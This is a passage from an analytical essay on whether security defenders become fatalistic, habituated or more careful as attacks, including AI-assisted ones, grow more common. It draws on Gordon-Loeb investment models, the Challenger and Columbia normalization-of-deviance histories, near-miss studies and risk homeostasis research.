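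In the division formula, S = v/(az + 1)^b, where b also measures productivity. A given sum now cuts the vulnerability by the same proportion wherever it starts. With b equal to 1 and az equal to 1, it turns 50% into 25% and 90% into 45%. The best amount to spend is

z = [(v b a L)^(1/(b + 1)) − 1]/a

once v is high enough for this to be positive, and it keeps rising all the way to v = 1.

The table shows how far apart the two formulas are for a company with L of $100,000, aL of 10 and b of 1.

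| Chance that an attack succeeds (v) | Best spending, exponent formula | Best spending, division formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $3,600 | $0 |
| 0.3 | $10,700 | $7,300 |
| 0.5 | $17,900 | $12,400 |
| 0.7 | $25,700 | $16,500 |
| 0.8 | $26,000 | $18,300 |
| 0.9 | $0 | $20,000 |

Under either formula, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 37% of the expected loss, vL. But if a company thinks an attack has a 90% chance of success, it should spend nothing under the exponent formula, and more than at any lower vulnerability under the division formula. The case for giving up therefore depends on which formula is more accurate, and Gordon and Loeb chose both formulas partly for their simplicity.

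Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objects that under the exponent formula a company whose vulnerability is exactly 1 can never reduce it, however much it spends, and doubts that any real threat behaves like this. But Tanaka and Matsuura found in Japanese data that the exponent formula fitted email viruses better than the division formula did. Willemson calls this evidence "rather remote" because other formulas might fit even better, but accepts that the exponent formula may turn out to describe reality best.

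Some information does seem to behave this way. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its business units. So many employees and outsiders know about the plan that watching them all would cost too much, even for mild secrecy. By contrast, a flaw in a web server may give any attacker a near-certain way in, but a free patch can close it completely. Neither formula allows for this, because in both, every extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. Ebel and Mitra report in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* that Hausken studied a formula in which spending becomes more productive at first and then less so. The best amount to spend can then exceed 37% of the expected loss.

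How a company uses the money it saves also matters. Gordon and Loeb's v measures the vulnerability of one set of information, and they advise companies to protect what money can protect. A company that gives up on one hopeless system and moves the budget to one it has a better chance of protecting is setting priorities, and its total spending need not fall. An executive who uses the same model to justify a small budget for the whole company would have to show that all of the company's information is close to indefensible.

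### An attacker who responds

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) add an attacker who sees how well the defender has protected the system and then decides how many attempts to make. If each attempt has a chance s of success, the chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ʸ, the same formula as Kerwin's. Because each attempt costs the attacker money, and an easy target needs only a few attempts while a very hard one isn't worth trying, the attacker makes the most attempts on targets of intermediate difficulty.

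A half-hearted defense can backfire by drawing more attempts. In one example, which uses the exponent formula, the defender could lose $100,000, the attacker could gain the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000. The attacker stops once the chance of success per attempt falls to about 9.5%. The defender should either spend enough to reach that level or spend nothing, and the better choice changes at a starting vulnerability of about 0.80.

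Just below the point where the defender gives up, the best spending is around $90,000. Gordon and Loeb's formula gives about $26,000 for the same defender. Ebel and Mitra conclude that defenders should generally spend substantially more than the older model advises, in some cases nearly as much as they stand to lose. But the defender in this example also gives up sooner, at 0.80 instead of 0.89.

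If AI cut the cost of each attempt to $1,000, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success to about 1% to deter the attacker. For a system that starts at a vulnerability of 0.5, deterrence would cost about $57,000, up from about $24,000. The defender should also give up at a lower starting vulnerability, about 0.66 instead of 0.80. AI could therefore give well-protected organizations a reason to spend more and badly protected ones a reason to stop trying.

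This is probably the best theoretical case that defenders can rationally give up, but it relies on strong assumptions. The defender has to know what the attacker stands to gain, the attacker has to know how vulnerable the system is, and both have to care only about money. A government that wants military secrets may keep trying long after a thief would have stopped. The doubts about the exponent formula also apply to this example. With the division formula, Ebel and Mitra found cases where a defender with a very vulnerable system should still spend something.

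### Harm that happens once and harm that adds up

In these models, a second breach does no further damage. Gordon and Loeb say so in a footnote about a company facing two threats: "once you're shot dead, additional threats are irrelevant." Kerwin expects people to be fatalistic about a condition when they cannot detect it straight away and see it as incurable and as either present or absent.

If each breach instead adds its own harm, c, and each attack has a chance x of succeeding, then one more attack adds xc of harm on average, regardless of whether other attacks succeed. This always rises with x, so a defender who becomes more pessimistic about x should become more careful at every level of risk. For example, a fifth attack adds five times as much harm on average when x is 50% as when it is 10%.

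Breaches can cause both one-time and repeated harm. Once thieves have copied a secret design, a second theft usually adds little harm. But a company that recovers from ransomware can lose its systems again the next month, and each extra day offline costs more. An organization can also clean up after a breach, whereas a person with HIV cannot clear the infection. Hugging Face did so after the July intrusion and again had something to protect. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) considers an organization that faces a massive number of clustered attacks, some of which succeed. This is closer to a large company's situation than a single fatal attack is.

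A small recurring cost is enough to remove the fatalism. In the example of the company with four unavoidable attacks, suppose the first breach causes a one-time loss F and every breach, including the first, also costs c. If the chance of success per attack rises from 20% to 50%, the expected one-time loss from a fifth attack falls by about 5% of F, but the expected recurring cost rises by 30% of c. The company should therefore become more careful if c is more than about 17% of F. Many organizations would exceed that threshold, given the cost of investigating a breach, rebuilding systems and stopping work in the meantime. Rational fatalism looks like a poor guide for most of them, though it may suit a defender protecting a single secret that too many people know.

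Catastrophic AI risk, as people usually define it, is closer to the all-or-nothing case, because humanity can go extinct only once. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events." The paper argues that this view leaves out another path, in which smaller harms from AI build up until they pass a critical threshold. On that path, one more harm could matter a lot when society is near the threshold and much less when it is far from it, so more danger could be a reason for either more care or less.

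Philosophers have debated a version of rational fatalism about human extinction. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that people who think the risk of extinction is very high should put a lower value on reducing it. Like Kerwin's argument, his depends on later dangers that nobody can avoid. If every century carries a 20% chance of extinction, people who survive this one can expect about four more centuries, while at 1% they can expect about 99. Preventing a catastrophe now therefore saves much less if another is likely to follow soon. Thorstad allows for an exception if the risk is high now but will soon fall very low, though he considers this assumption questionable.

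*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the future could hold so many people that the value of reducing the risk stays enormous even when divided by 100. This reply relies on a small chance of 10⁵² future people, so it will not convince anyone who distrusts such numbers. But Thorstad's argument is mainly about the value of the distant future, and people alive today have a reason to avoid a catastrophe whatever happens in later centuries.

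The size of the loss matters for the same reason. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because their model assumes a company that cares only about average losses, and few people would gamble that way with everything they have. In the earlier illustration, where each attack had a 50% chance of success, avoiding a fifth attack lowered the chance of disaster by 3.1 percentage points. If the disaster is a loss of $100,000, that reduction is worth about $3,100, and a busy company might reasonably skip it. The same reduction in the chance of human extinction would justify an enormous effort.

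## The case that warning signs become routine

People who have given up, whether from helplessness or calculation, still think a breach is likely. Defenders can also grow careless because they come to believe that things are fine. If an alert fires every night and nothing follows, or a server goes a year without a patch and nobody breaks in, the alert or the missing patch eventually stops looking like a problem. On this view, the danger of living with constant risk is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening.

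The best-known version is normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually comes to accept departures from its own safety standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan popularized the idea in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan was looking for an organization that broke its own rules and thought NASA was a typical case. But in the National Archives, she found that NASA had a clear way of making decisions and consistently followed it.

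### How NASA came to accept burned seals

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Each joint had two rings, the second as a backup. After a flight, engineers took the recovered boosters apart and inspected the rings.

In Vaughan's five-step sequence, engineers find a signal of danger, such as a burned O-ring, officially acknowledge the possible danger, review the evidence, and officially accept the risk. Then the shuttle flies again, and if it returns, the accepted damage becomes the standard for the next review. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls the first acceptance the critical decision because later risk assessments used it as a precedent.

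The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage. The table shows how that standard changed.

| Flight | What engineers found | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring, and began tests |
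| February 1984 | Gas had eroded first rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed first rings and heated a second | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had lost 0.032 | Engineers blamed a leak test too weak to reveal a bad seal, and raised its pressure |

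In 1984 engineers were still investigating why the rings burned and suspected that the leak test was blowing holes in the putty. But the case for flying in the meantime depended on the rings not burning through, and the margin was about 5%. The next year's damage was nearly double the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, explained that the calculation was based on the first ring sealing. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for this type of joint, engineers should have doubted it for the other type too.

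Mulloy responded by placing a formal constraint on launches, which required every later review to address the problem, but he then waived it for each flight. He told the commission that reviewers considered whether the latest damage was "within our experience base." But that base included the damage from earlier flights, so it grew each time a shuttle returned with worse damage.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed while engineers were still working on a repair. The engineer who wrote the internal request explained it to the commission by saying, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called that entry an error.

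### Why each decision looked reasonable

Vaughan sorts the warnings into mixed, weak and routine signals. Signals were mixed when engineers found damage and made a correction, and several flights without damage followed. Engineers considered the signal from the January 1985 flight weak. The shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights, and they suspected that the cold had contributed to the damage, but they thought such weather was unlikely to return.

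By mid-1985 erosion had become routine, and Vaughan found that it even reassured the engineers, because they had predicted it. NASA had raised the pressure of the leak test in two steps to make sure the rings sat properly, and the extra pressure blew holes in the putty. According to the commission, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose with each step, from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. An increase is less alarming when its cause is known, but the gas was still burning the rings.

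NASA also expected trouble. The shuttle was a new kind of vehicle that came back from every flight with something to repair, and in 1981 the agency wrote a procedure for accepting the risks that remained after it had done all it could. Vaughan argues that a problem at NASA was therefore not in itself a warning. "When, not if" may do harm in computer security in the same way, because a team that expects breaches can take a small one as confirmation of the forecast and never ask what failed. Still, NASA sometimes stopped launches for months over faults, such as bad wiring, that could clearly destroy a shuttle.

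On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast was lower, and thirty-four people in three places discussed the advice by telephone for two hours. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry and included data that weakened their case. Some data suggested that the O-rings would hold at 30°F, and other data showed damage at 75°F. They had used some of the same material to recommend earlier launches. NASA managers attacked the analysis, and four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation.

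One of the managers' mistakes was to compare only the flights with damage, which were spread over a wide range of temperatures. When the commission added the flights without damage, it saw a clear link between cold and damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

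NASA's culture also required numbers from anyone who wanted to stop a launch. Vaughan thinks numbers should have been necessary to fly, and engineers' worries should have been enough to wait. Whenever an analyst wants to take a server offline, there is the same question of whether the analyst has to prove it is dangerous or its owner has to prove it is safe.

Vaughan concluded that the disaster was a "mistake, not misconduct." The people at NASA believed that their analysis had shown the flight to be safe. If managers had thought they were taking a deadly risk, they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, had compared the launches to Russian roulette, but a person playing that game knows that the next shot may kill.

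Vaughan also writes that managers obeyed every launch decision rule, but the commission's record shows that this claim is too strong. NASA required Marshall Space Flight Center, where Mulloy worked, to report launch constraints to a higher level, and managers at that level apparently never learned of this one. Still, failing to pass on a report is very different from knowingly risking seven lives.

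### Foam strikes on Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return, and all seven crew members died.

The design rules said that the shuttle's external tank must shed no debris that could endanger the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts that debris did so much damage on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, that workers had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty approving the flight if they had known this would happen. But the shuttle landed safely, and with each later landing NASA came to see foam from the tank less as a danger and more as a repair job between flights.

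In October 2002, a piece of foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off near the strut that joined the fuel tank to the shuttle, and struck a booster. NASA had declared every earlier foam loss it noticed from this spot a formal anomaly, which it had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time, managers only assigned someone to study the cause. They set the deadline for after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

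At the review for the flight in between, a manager presented the tank as "safe to fly with no new concerns," partly because foam had never done dangerous damage in 112 flights. Even if foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance of 112 safe flights in a row would be about 32%. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The board later found that it had come off on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. NASA found two of the seven only after the board asked it to look through the images.

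The board concluded that the O-ring and foam histories had followed the same path, and compared NASA's idea of normal experience to "an elastic waistband." According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, so it does not independently support her argument. The board's account of the foam decisions is still good evidence because it rests on NASA's own meeting records and slides.

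Several of Thiokol's engineers had warned in writing about the O-rings months before the Challenger accident. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found no similar record of growing concern about foam, so defenders cannot rely on worried employees to warn them when their standards slip.

### What people learn from a lucky escape

Two disasters can't show that a run of luck makes people careless, because NASA's tight budget and launch schedule could also explain them. Experimenters have tried to isolate the effect of luck by studying near misses, events that could have ended in serious harm but did not.

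Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and then feel safer. In one experiment, people assessed a manager whose risky decision had turned out well only through luck, and they treated the result as a success. In another, all participants saw the same data on failures, but those who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley think near misses mainly change how dangerous a choice feels, rather than the calculated chance of failure.

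A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied responses to known hazards such as hurricanes. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen made riskier choices afterwards, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

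NASA had a near miss of this kind in 1988. Debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and exposed its skin to the heat of re-entry, but a thick aluminum plate happened to lie under that spot. The mission's commander told the board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through. People could conclude that a shuttle can lose a tile and land safely, or that the crew survived because of where the tile was.

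At least one experiment has tested how near misses affect computer security decisions. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, Rosoff, Cui and John varied whether people had a previous near miss in mind and whether the description of a decision emphasized gains or losses. When it emphasized gains, the near miss made people more likely to choose the safer response, the opposite of what simple habituation would predict. The result could fit the hurricane research if people saw the near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but that explanation comes after the fact. The experiment is a reason not to assume that every intrusion that does no harm makes a security team less alert.

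The PHP flaws of October 2026 were a near miss for defenders on a very large scale. Someone who left a server unpatched for weeks and escaped attack could conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated, or could notice, as Whittaker did, that the flaws happened to be hard to exploit. Nobody seems to have measured which conclusion defenders drew, or whether it affected how fast they installed the next patch.

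An organization's priorities may matter as much as the psychology of its staff. Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied two decades of anomalies on NASA's unmanned flights. People were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency put safety ahead of other goals, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). So long exposure does not always lead to habituation. Habituation is also harder to measure as a result, because a fall in reported near misses can mean that fewer happened or that people stopped mentioning them.

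### How a postponed patch becomes permanent

*IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) applied the idea to computer security. It argues that people undermine good security practices as soon as they become inconvenient, that organizations ignore this, and that false alarms make teams less diligent. It does not trace this process at any one company. Ray Dillinger gave a small example in a comment on the essay. Someone who had lost a company's entire email archive asked for help, reported having seen an error message, and was astonished when Dillinger asked what the message was.

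Vaughan's mechanism is easier to see in a hypothetical case. A company requires staff to install critical patches within 14 days. One patch would break an old billing program on a server, so the server's owner asks for a 30-day exception. The security team reviews the request and sensibly approves it on condition that the server stays cut off from the internet.

A month later the replacement program isn't ready. Nothing has gone wrong, so the reviewer extends the exception by 90 days. When that runs out, a supplier needs remote access to the billing program, and the reviewer allows it because the server has run safely without the patch for four months. But the server was cut off during those months, so they are almost no evidence of the risk it faces now. By the end of the year the company has a server with a known flaw open to the internet, which nobody would have approved in January. Another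 team cites this exception when asking for its own.

Everyone in this story followed the procedure and had signed approval. The mistake was to compare each request with the last approval instead of with the 14-day rule and the reasons for it.

A year without a breach justifies only a little reassurance. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks the server's yearly chance of a breach is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, which averages 12.5%. Each year without a breach makes the lower figure more plausible. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the average should fall to 11.9% after one such year and 10.6% after three. A reviewer who considers the server safe by then has gone far beyond the evidence, even if the company would have noticed any breach.

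The calculation also assumes that attackers' abilities stay the same. The PHP bugs went unexploited for two years because people couldn't yet exploit them, and AI was about to change that. Leaving the bugs alone may have been reasonable in 2024, and it isn't clear that anyone relaxed a written standard to do so. But defenders who accept a flaw because attackers can't use it need to reassess that decision when attackers get better tools, even if there have been no incidents to prompt them.

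### Drift, learning and plain rule-breaking

People usually look for normalization of deviance after a disaster, when they already know which warning mattered. NASA's engineers dealt with many anomalies on every flight and accepted a great many that never hurt anyone, but historians rarely write about those. The histories of Challenger and Columbia can therefore show how an organization drifts into disaster, but not how often accepting an anomaly ends badly. Vaughan guarded against hindsight by reconstructing the decisions in the order people made them, though the case she studied was still one that ended in disaster. Madsen's research is useful here because it covers two decades of flights and did not start from an accident.

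Sometimes the original standard was wrong. An organization that never relaxed a rule in light of experience would waste effort on harmless things, and its staff might stop taking its rules seriously. Engineers who revise a prediction after a test flight are doing their job, but they go through much the same steps as engineers who are gradually coming to accept a danger. AI companies have the same difficulty telling the two apart when they revise their safety limits.

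People also apply the term too broadly. Schneier's essay describes a process in which "flagrant violations of procedure become normal" although everyone involved knows better. Another reader, commenting as AlanS, objected that this is nearly the reverse of what Vaughan found, since the people at NASA did not think they were violating anything. The objection is right, and the distinction affects which remedies can work. If staff share passwords because the approved method is slow, a manager can enforce the rule or fix the method. Stricter enforcement would not help with the billing server, because staff there obeyed the rules and the problem was the approvals themselves.

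One way to tell drift from learning is to check the reasons people recorded when they relaxed the standard. If they were learning, those reasons should include new knowledge about the danger, such as a test showing that the flaw can't be reached from outside. If the only reason is that nothing has happened yet, the change is probably drift. How people react to a failed prediction also helps distinguish the two. After the 0.171-inch erosion, engineers who were learning would have reopened their analysis of every joint, as Ride suggested.

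A company could test whether its standard has drifted by taking a random sample of its current exceptions, removing all mention of earlier approvals, and asking reviewers from outside the team to judge each one against the original rule. The standard has drifted if the outside reviewers reject most of the exceptions the regular reviewers keep renewing, and can't point to anything the regular reviewers have learned that would explain the difference.

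It would also need to follow every exception, not only those that end in a breach. If reviewers put the risk of each of 100 exceptions at 1% a year, the company should expect about one breach a year from the group. Five in one year would be hard to explain by chance. With such records from many companies, researchers could check whether exceptions accumulate faster where managers say a breach is inevitable. That would test whether habituation is linked to expecting a breach, which neither the shuttle histories nor the near-miss experiments do.

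## The case that people return to a level of risk they accept

Helplessness, calculated surrender and habituation would each make defenders less careful as attacks become more common. Risk homeostasis, a theory that the psychologist Gerald Wilde developed mainly from road accidents, predicts that they would become more careful. According to the theory, people who perceive more risk than they accept take more care until the risk returns to the level they accept. They take less care only when they perceive less risk than that.

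### How the loop works

Wilde models risk-taking on a thermostat. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains the theory using drivers. In this theory, drivers have a target level of risk, which is the amount they will accept in exchange for the benefits of driving. A driver senses some chance of an accident, compares it with the target, and speeds up or slows down to close the gap. Over a year, these decisions together produce the accident rate. After a delay, that rate affects how dangerous the surviving drivers think the roads are, and they adjust again.

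This loop does not change the target, just as a thermostat does not change its own temperature setting. Better brakes or wider roads should therefore reduce accidents only until drivers notice the improvement and drive faster. Wilde predicts that if a new cigarette were half as deadly, smokers would smoke twice as many. Only a lower target brings a lasting improvement. The one exception is people who consistently misjudge the risk, who will stay above or below their target, just as a faulty thermometer keeps a house too hot or too cold.

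People can have a target level of risk above zero without enjoying danger. Wilde thinks they settle on the level where the overall trade-off looks best to them, so the target depends on the benefits and drawbacks they expect from both the risky and the safe choice. If the safe choice becomes more burdensome, he would expect them to accept more risk.

Risk compensation is a weaker claim. James Hedlund, who reviewed the research, describes it as the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. It doesn't require that people have a target level of risk, or that they use up all of the added safety. According to *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory*, the economist Sam Peltzman introduced the idea in 1975 to explain why safety features might help less than engineers predicted, and Wilde added the feedback loop in 1982. The general idea has held up better than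 Peltzman's conclusion that American car safety standards had no overall effect, which *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, describes as since proven wrong.

The traffic researcher Leonard Evans offers a convenient way to compare the two claims. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991), the safety gain that actually follows a change is

actual gain = (1 + f) × expected gain

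where the expected gain assumes that nobody changes their behavior, and f measures how people respond. If f is 0, they don't respond at all. Risk compensation puts f somewhere between 0 and −1, and risk homeostasis says that it ends up at −1, so that nothing remains of the gain.

In one of Evans's experiments, drivers waited at a crossing in a car whose acceleration the experimenters could restrict, and chose the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. Full acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. This used up about three quarters of the extra time (f = −0.74), so they were still safer than with restricted acceleration.

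### Taxis with better brakes

The best-known test of Wilde's theory took place in Munich in the 1980s and involved anti-lock brakes, which keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. The brakes did well on test tracks, and an analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl used Wilde's theory to make the opposite prediction. Under the theory, the brakes would not change how much risk drivers accepted, so drivers would cancel out the benefit by being less careful.

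The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment mattered because reckless drivers may be more likely to buy cars with good brakes, which would make the brakes look useless. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net difference. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes worked in certain conditions.

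This is good evidence of compensation but weaker evidence that f was −1. Evans points out that the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced the total harm. A study could also find no difference because it had too few crashes to detect one. Researchers would need about 1,000 crashes in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% reduction, and a taxi fleet might not supply that many.

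### Seat belts

The evidence on seat belts is more mixed. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites an experiment in which habitual non-users drove faster and followed the car in front more closely once they had to buckle up. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* adds that newly belted drivers changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later, but concludes that this did not cancel the belts' protection. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk homeostasis in information security*, cite two other studies that found no riskier driving among belt wearers. They also describe an experiment by Streff and Geller in which people drove faster after switching from no belt to a belt, but a comparison between separate groups of belted and unbelted drivers found no such effect, so people may respond more to the change than to the belt itself.

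If belts made drivers reckless, more people outside the car should be killed. *Risk compensation or risk reduction* (2007) tested this using annual death rates from American states between 1985 and 2002, and found that seat belt laws were associated with greater safety for both the people in the cars and everyone else. This agrees with Evans, who puts f for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2, so if anything belts may remind people to be careful.

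Evans has a plausible explanation for why brakes and belts differ. Drivers notice better brakes every time they stop, and can use them to drive faster. A belt only matters in a serious crash, which most drivers regard as a remote possibility. Evans knows of no case where drivers responded measurably to a safety change they couldn't see.

Some people also compensate more than others. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* found that drivers in Israel whose cars had certain safety systems got more speeding tickets, but only among those who also got parking tickets.

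### The critics and Wilde's reply

This theory has annoyed people to a degree unusual in accident research. Renaud and Warkentin report that O'Neill and Williams likened it to the belief that the earth is flat. Evans had made the same comparison in 1991, and complained that under criticism the theory had become "a moving nebulous target claiming everything and nothing."

Evans bases one objection on the fact that deaths per mile on one class of rural American road were about nine times as high as on urban interstate highways. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, so drivers could equalize that risk only by driving one-ninth as fast on the rural road, or about 7 miles an hour if they do 65 on the interstate. Drivers obviously don't slow down that much. Wilde could answer that they misjudge how dangerous rural roads are, or that the theory concerns averages over time rather than each stretch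 of road, but either answer would make the theory predict less.

The deeper problem is that nobody can observe a person's target level of risk. If accidents fall after a safety measure and stay down, a supporter can always say that people's targets fell too. Adams (1988), who thinks researchers often underestimate risk compensation, still judged the full theory "plausible but untestable", partly because no single index captures all the harm from accidents. When some American states repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, Adams took the deaths that followed as a sign that helmets encouraged recklessness, but Evans found that deaths in those states rose by about as much as one would expect if riders had only lost the protection of helmets.

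In *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, Wilde (1986) replied to a paper in which Evans had used seven cases to reject the theory. Wilde argued that the cases did not justify such a bold conclusion and that at least one was consistent with the theory.

Wilde's most interesting evidence comes from Sweden and Iceland, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents dropped at first, then returned to their earlier trend. In Wilde's reading, drivers took extra care at first, then relaxed when they learned that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. That looks like a return to an accepted level of risk, although a driver with no fixed target for risk would probably also be nervous at first and then get used to the change.

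Wilde also tried to tie the target level of risk to something people can measure. *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* relates traffic deaths per head in seven countries to the state of the economy, on the view that people accept less risk when they gain less from driving. This partly answers Adams, because unemployment figures don't depend on accident figures. But people also drive less in a recession, which would reduce deaths per head even if nobody had a target.

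The strong theory probably fails as a general law, but people often compensate when they can feel a change and gain something by responding to it. Defenders in computer security might therefore respond to danger in the same direction as drivers, even if they never return to exactly the same level of risk.

### Why security is a hard place to look

Kearney and Kruger (2016), in *Theorising on risk homeostasis in the context of information security behaviour*, reviewed the idea's use in security and called it under-explored. Renaud and Warkentin attribute this partly to research ethics, which forbid putting people in real danger to see how they respond. People in a simulation have nothing to lose and may just be trying to win the game. Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, found that people in a driving simulator more than made up for a change in risk. This supports the theory,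 but Wilde considered simulation studies a sham.

The theory also assumes that people can judge risk fairly well. Drivers get some feedback from skids and close calls, but a computer user may never learn that someone has stolen a password. Most people in security judge their risk poorly, so even if they do adjust their behavior toward a level of risk they accept, they could remain far from that level for years.

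Renaud and Warkentin apply Hedlund's four conditions for when risk compensation is likely. People must notice the protection, be personally affected by it, have a reason to change their behavior, and be free to change it. Ordinary users often don't notice their protection because antivirus software and spam filters work out of sight. In one experiment, participants ignored security warnings because the laptop belonged to the researcher and the danger didn't affect them personally.

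Professional defenders seem more likely to compensate because they choose the protective tools, see what the tools block, and always have other uses for the time saved. Executives who decide how many analysts to employ have a great deal of freedom to relax, though an analyst who must follow a fixed procedure for each alert has little.

Compensation isn't always a mistake. Renaud and Warkentin mention people who were more willing to use credit cards online because they knew their banks would refund fraudulent charges. They took more risk and got something useful for it. A company that tests its backups and then tries out new software more freely may be making an equally good choice.

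### Antivirus software and data specialists

The most direct evidence in security comes from *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020), which surveyed 1,072 people. Users of commercial antivirus software were significantly more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after Jardine corrected for two explanations that don't involve carelessness: people may buy the software after an attack, and the software may tell them about attacks that others miss.

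Among non-users, those who saw more danger in using email were somewhat less likely to report an incident. Antivirus users showed no such pattern, as one would expect if they relied on the software and took less care. The software's harmful effect shrank by about 7 percentage points with each year of use. After five years, users and non-users who saw more danger in email no longer differed detectably.

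Jardine's revised theory predicts harm in the short run and little or no effect in the long run. People could overestimate a new product, take too many risks, and correct themselves as incidents accumulate. But the survey compared people who had used the software for different lengths of time, so the improvement might also come from unlucky users giving up on it. Respondents also reported their own incidents, so the survey would miss any intrusion they didn't notice. Jardine claims only that the theory is plausible on preliminary evidence, which seems right.

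*Risk homeostasis and security fatigue* (2023) reports interviews with 12 data specialists at a large financial services company who regularly worked with sensitive information. They described how they perceived risks and adjusted their behavior, and they showed signs of security fatigue, the weariness that the NIST researchers had found among ordinary users. The study concludes that risk homeostasis is relevant to security. Interviews can show that people adjust, but showing that they return to a particular level of risk would require measuring it before and after. The fatigue may be the more useful finding, because it suggests that each precaution takes more effort when staff are tired, which by Wilde's reasoning should make them accept more risk.

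### What the theory predicts about AI attacks

Suppose a security team will accept a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, but after news of AI-assisted attacks it believes the chance is now 20%. Rational fatalism predicts that the team may take fewer precautions, because one more might hardly matter, whereas Wilde's theory predicts that it will add precautions until the risk feels like 5% again. It could patch faster, move to safer software, or stop using a system. Many defenders did something like this in October 2026, when they took websites offline to install the PHP fix.

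After the PHP scare, some defenders probably decided that they had overestimated the danger. The Swedish pattern suggests that they will then relax toward their old habits. This could look like habituation even if they have only corrected their estimate.

A defender who feels protected can also relax while attacks are getting worse. If the team buys an AI monitoring system and believes the risk is back to 5%, it has no reason to keep up the extra work, whether or not the system works. The Munich drivers who overestimated their brakes made this mistake.

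The other way is to accept more risk. Suppose the team does everything it can afford and gets the risk down only to 12%. On Wilde's model, it should keep trying to reach its target, but real people get tired of this and accept a higher risk. Wilde's theory doesn't say that failure by itself changes the target, but Renaud and Warkentin collect evidence that the risk people tolerate shifts with habit and experience. AI might also raise the target by Wilde's own reasoning. More flaws mean more patches to test and more hours offline, which makes safety more expensive, and a company may expect large savings from giving AI agents broad access to its systems.

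A team that has settled for a 12% risk isn't fatalistic, because it still believes that its work keeps the risk at that level. It will probably respond if the risk rises to 20% again.

### Telling protection from resignation

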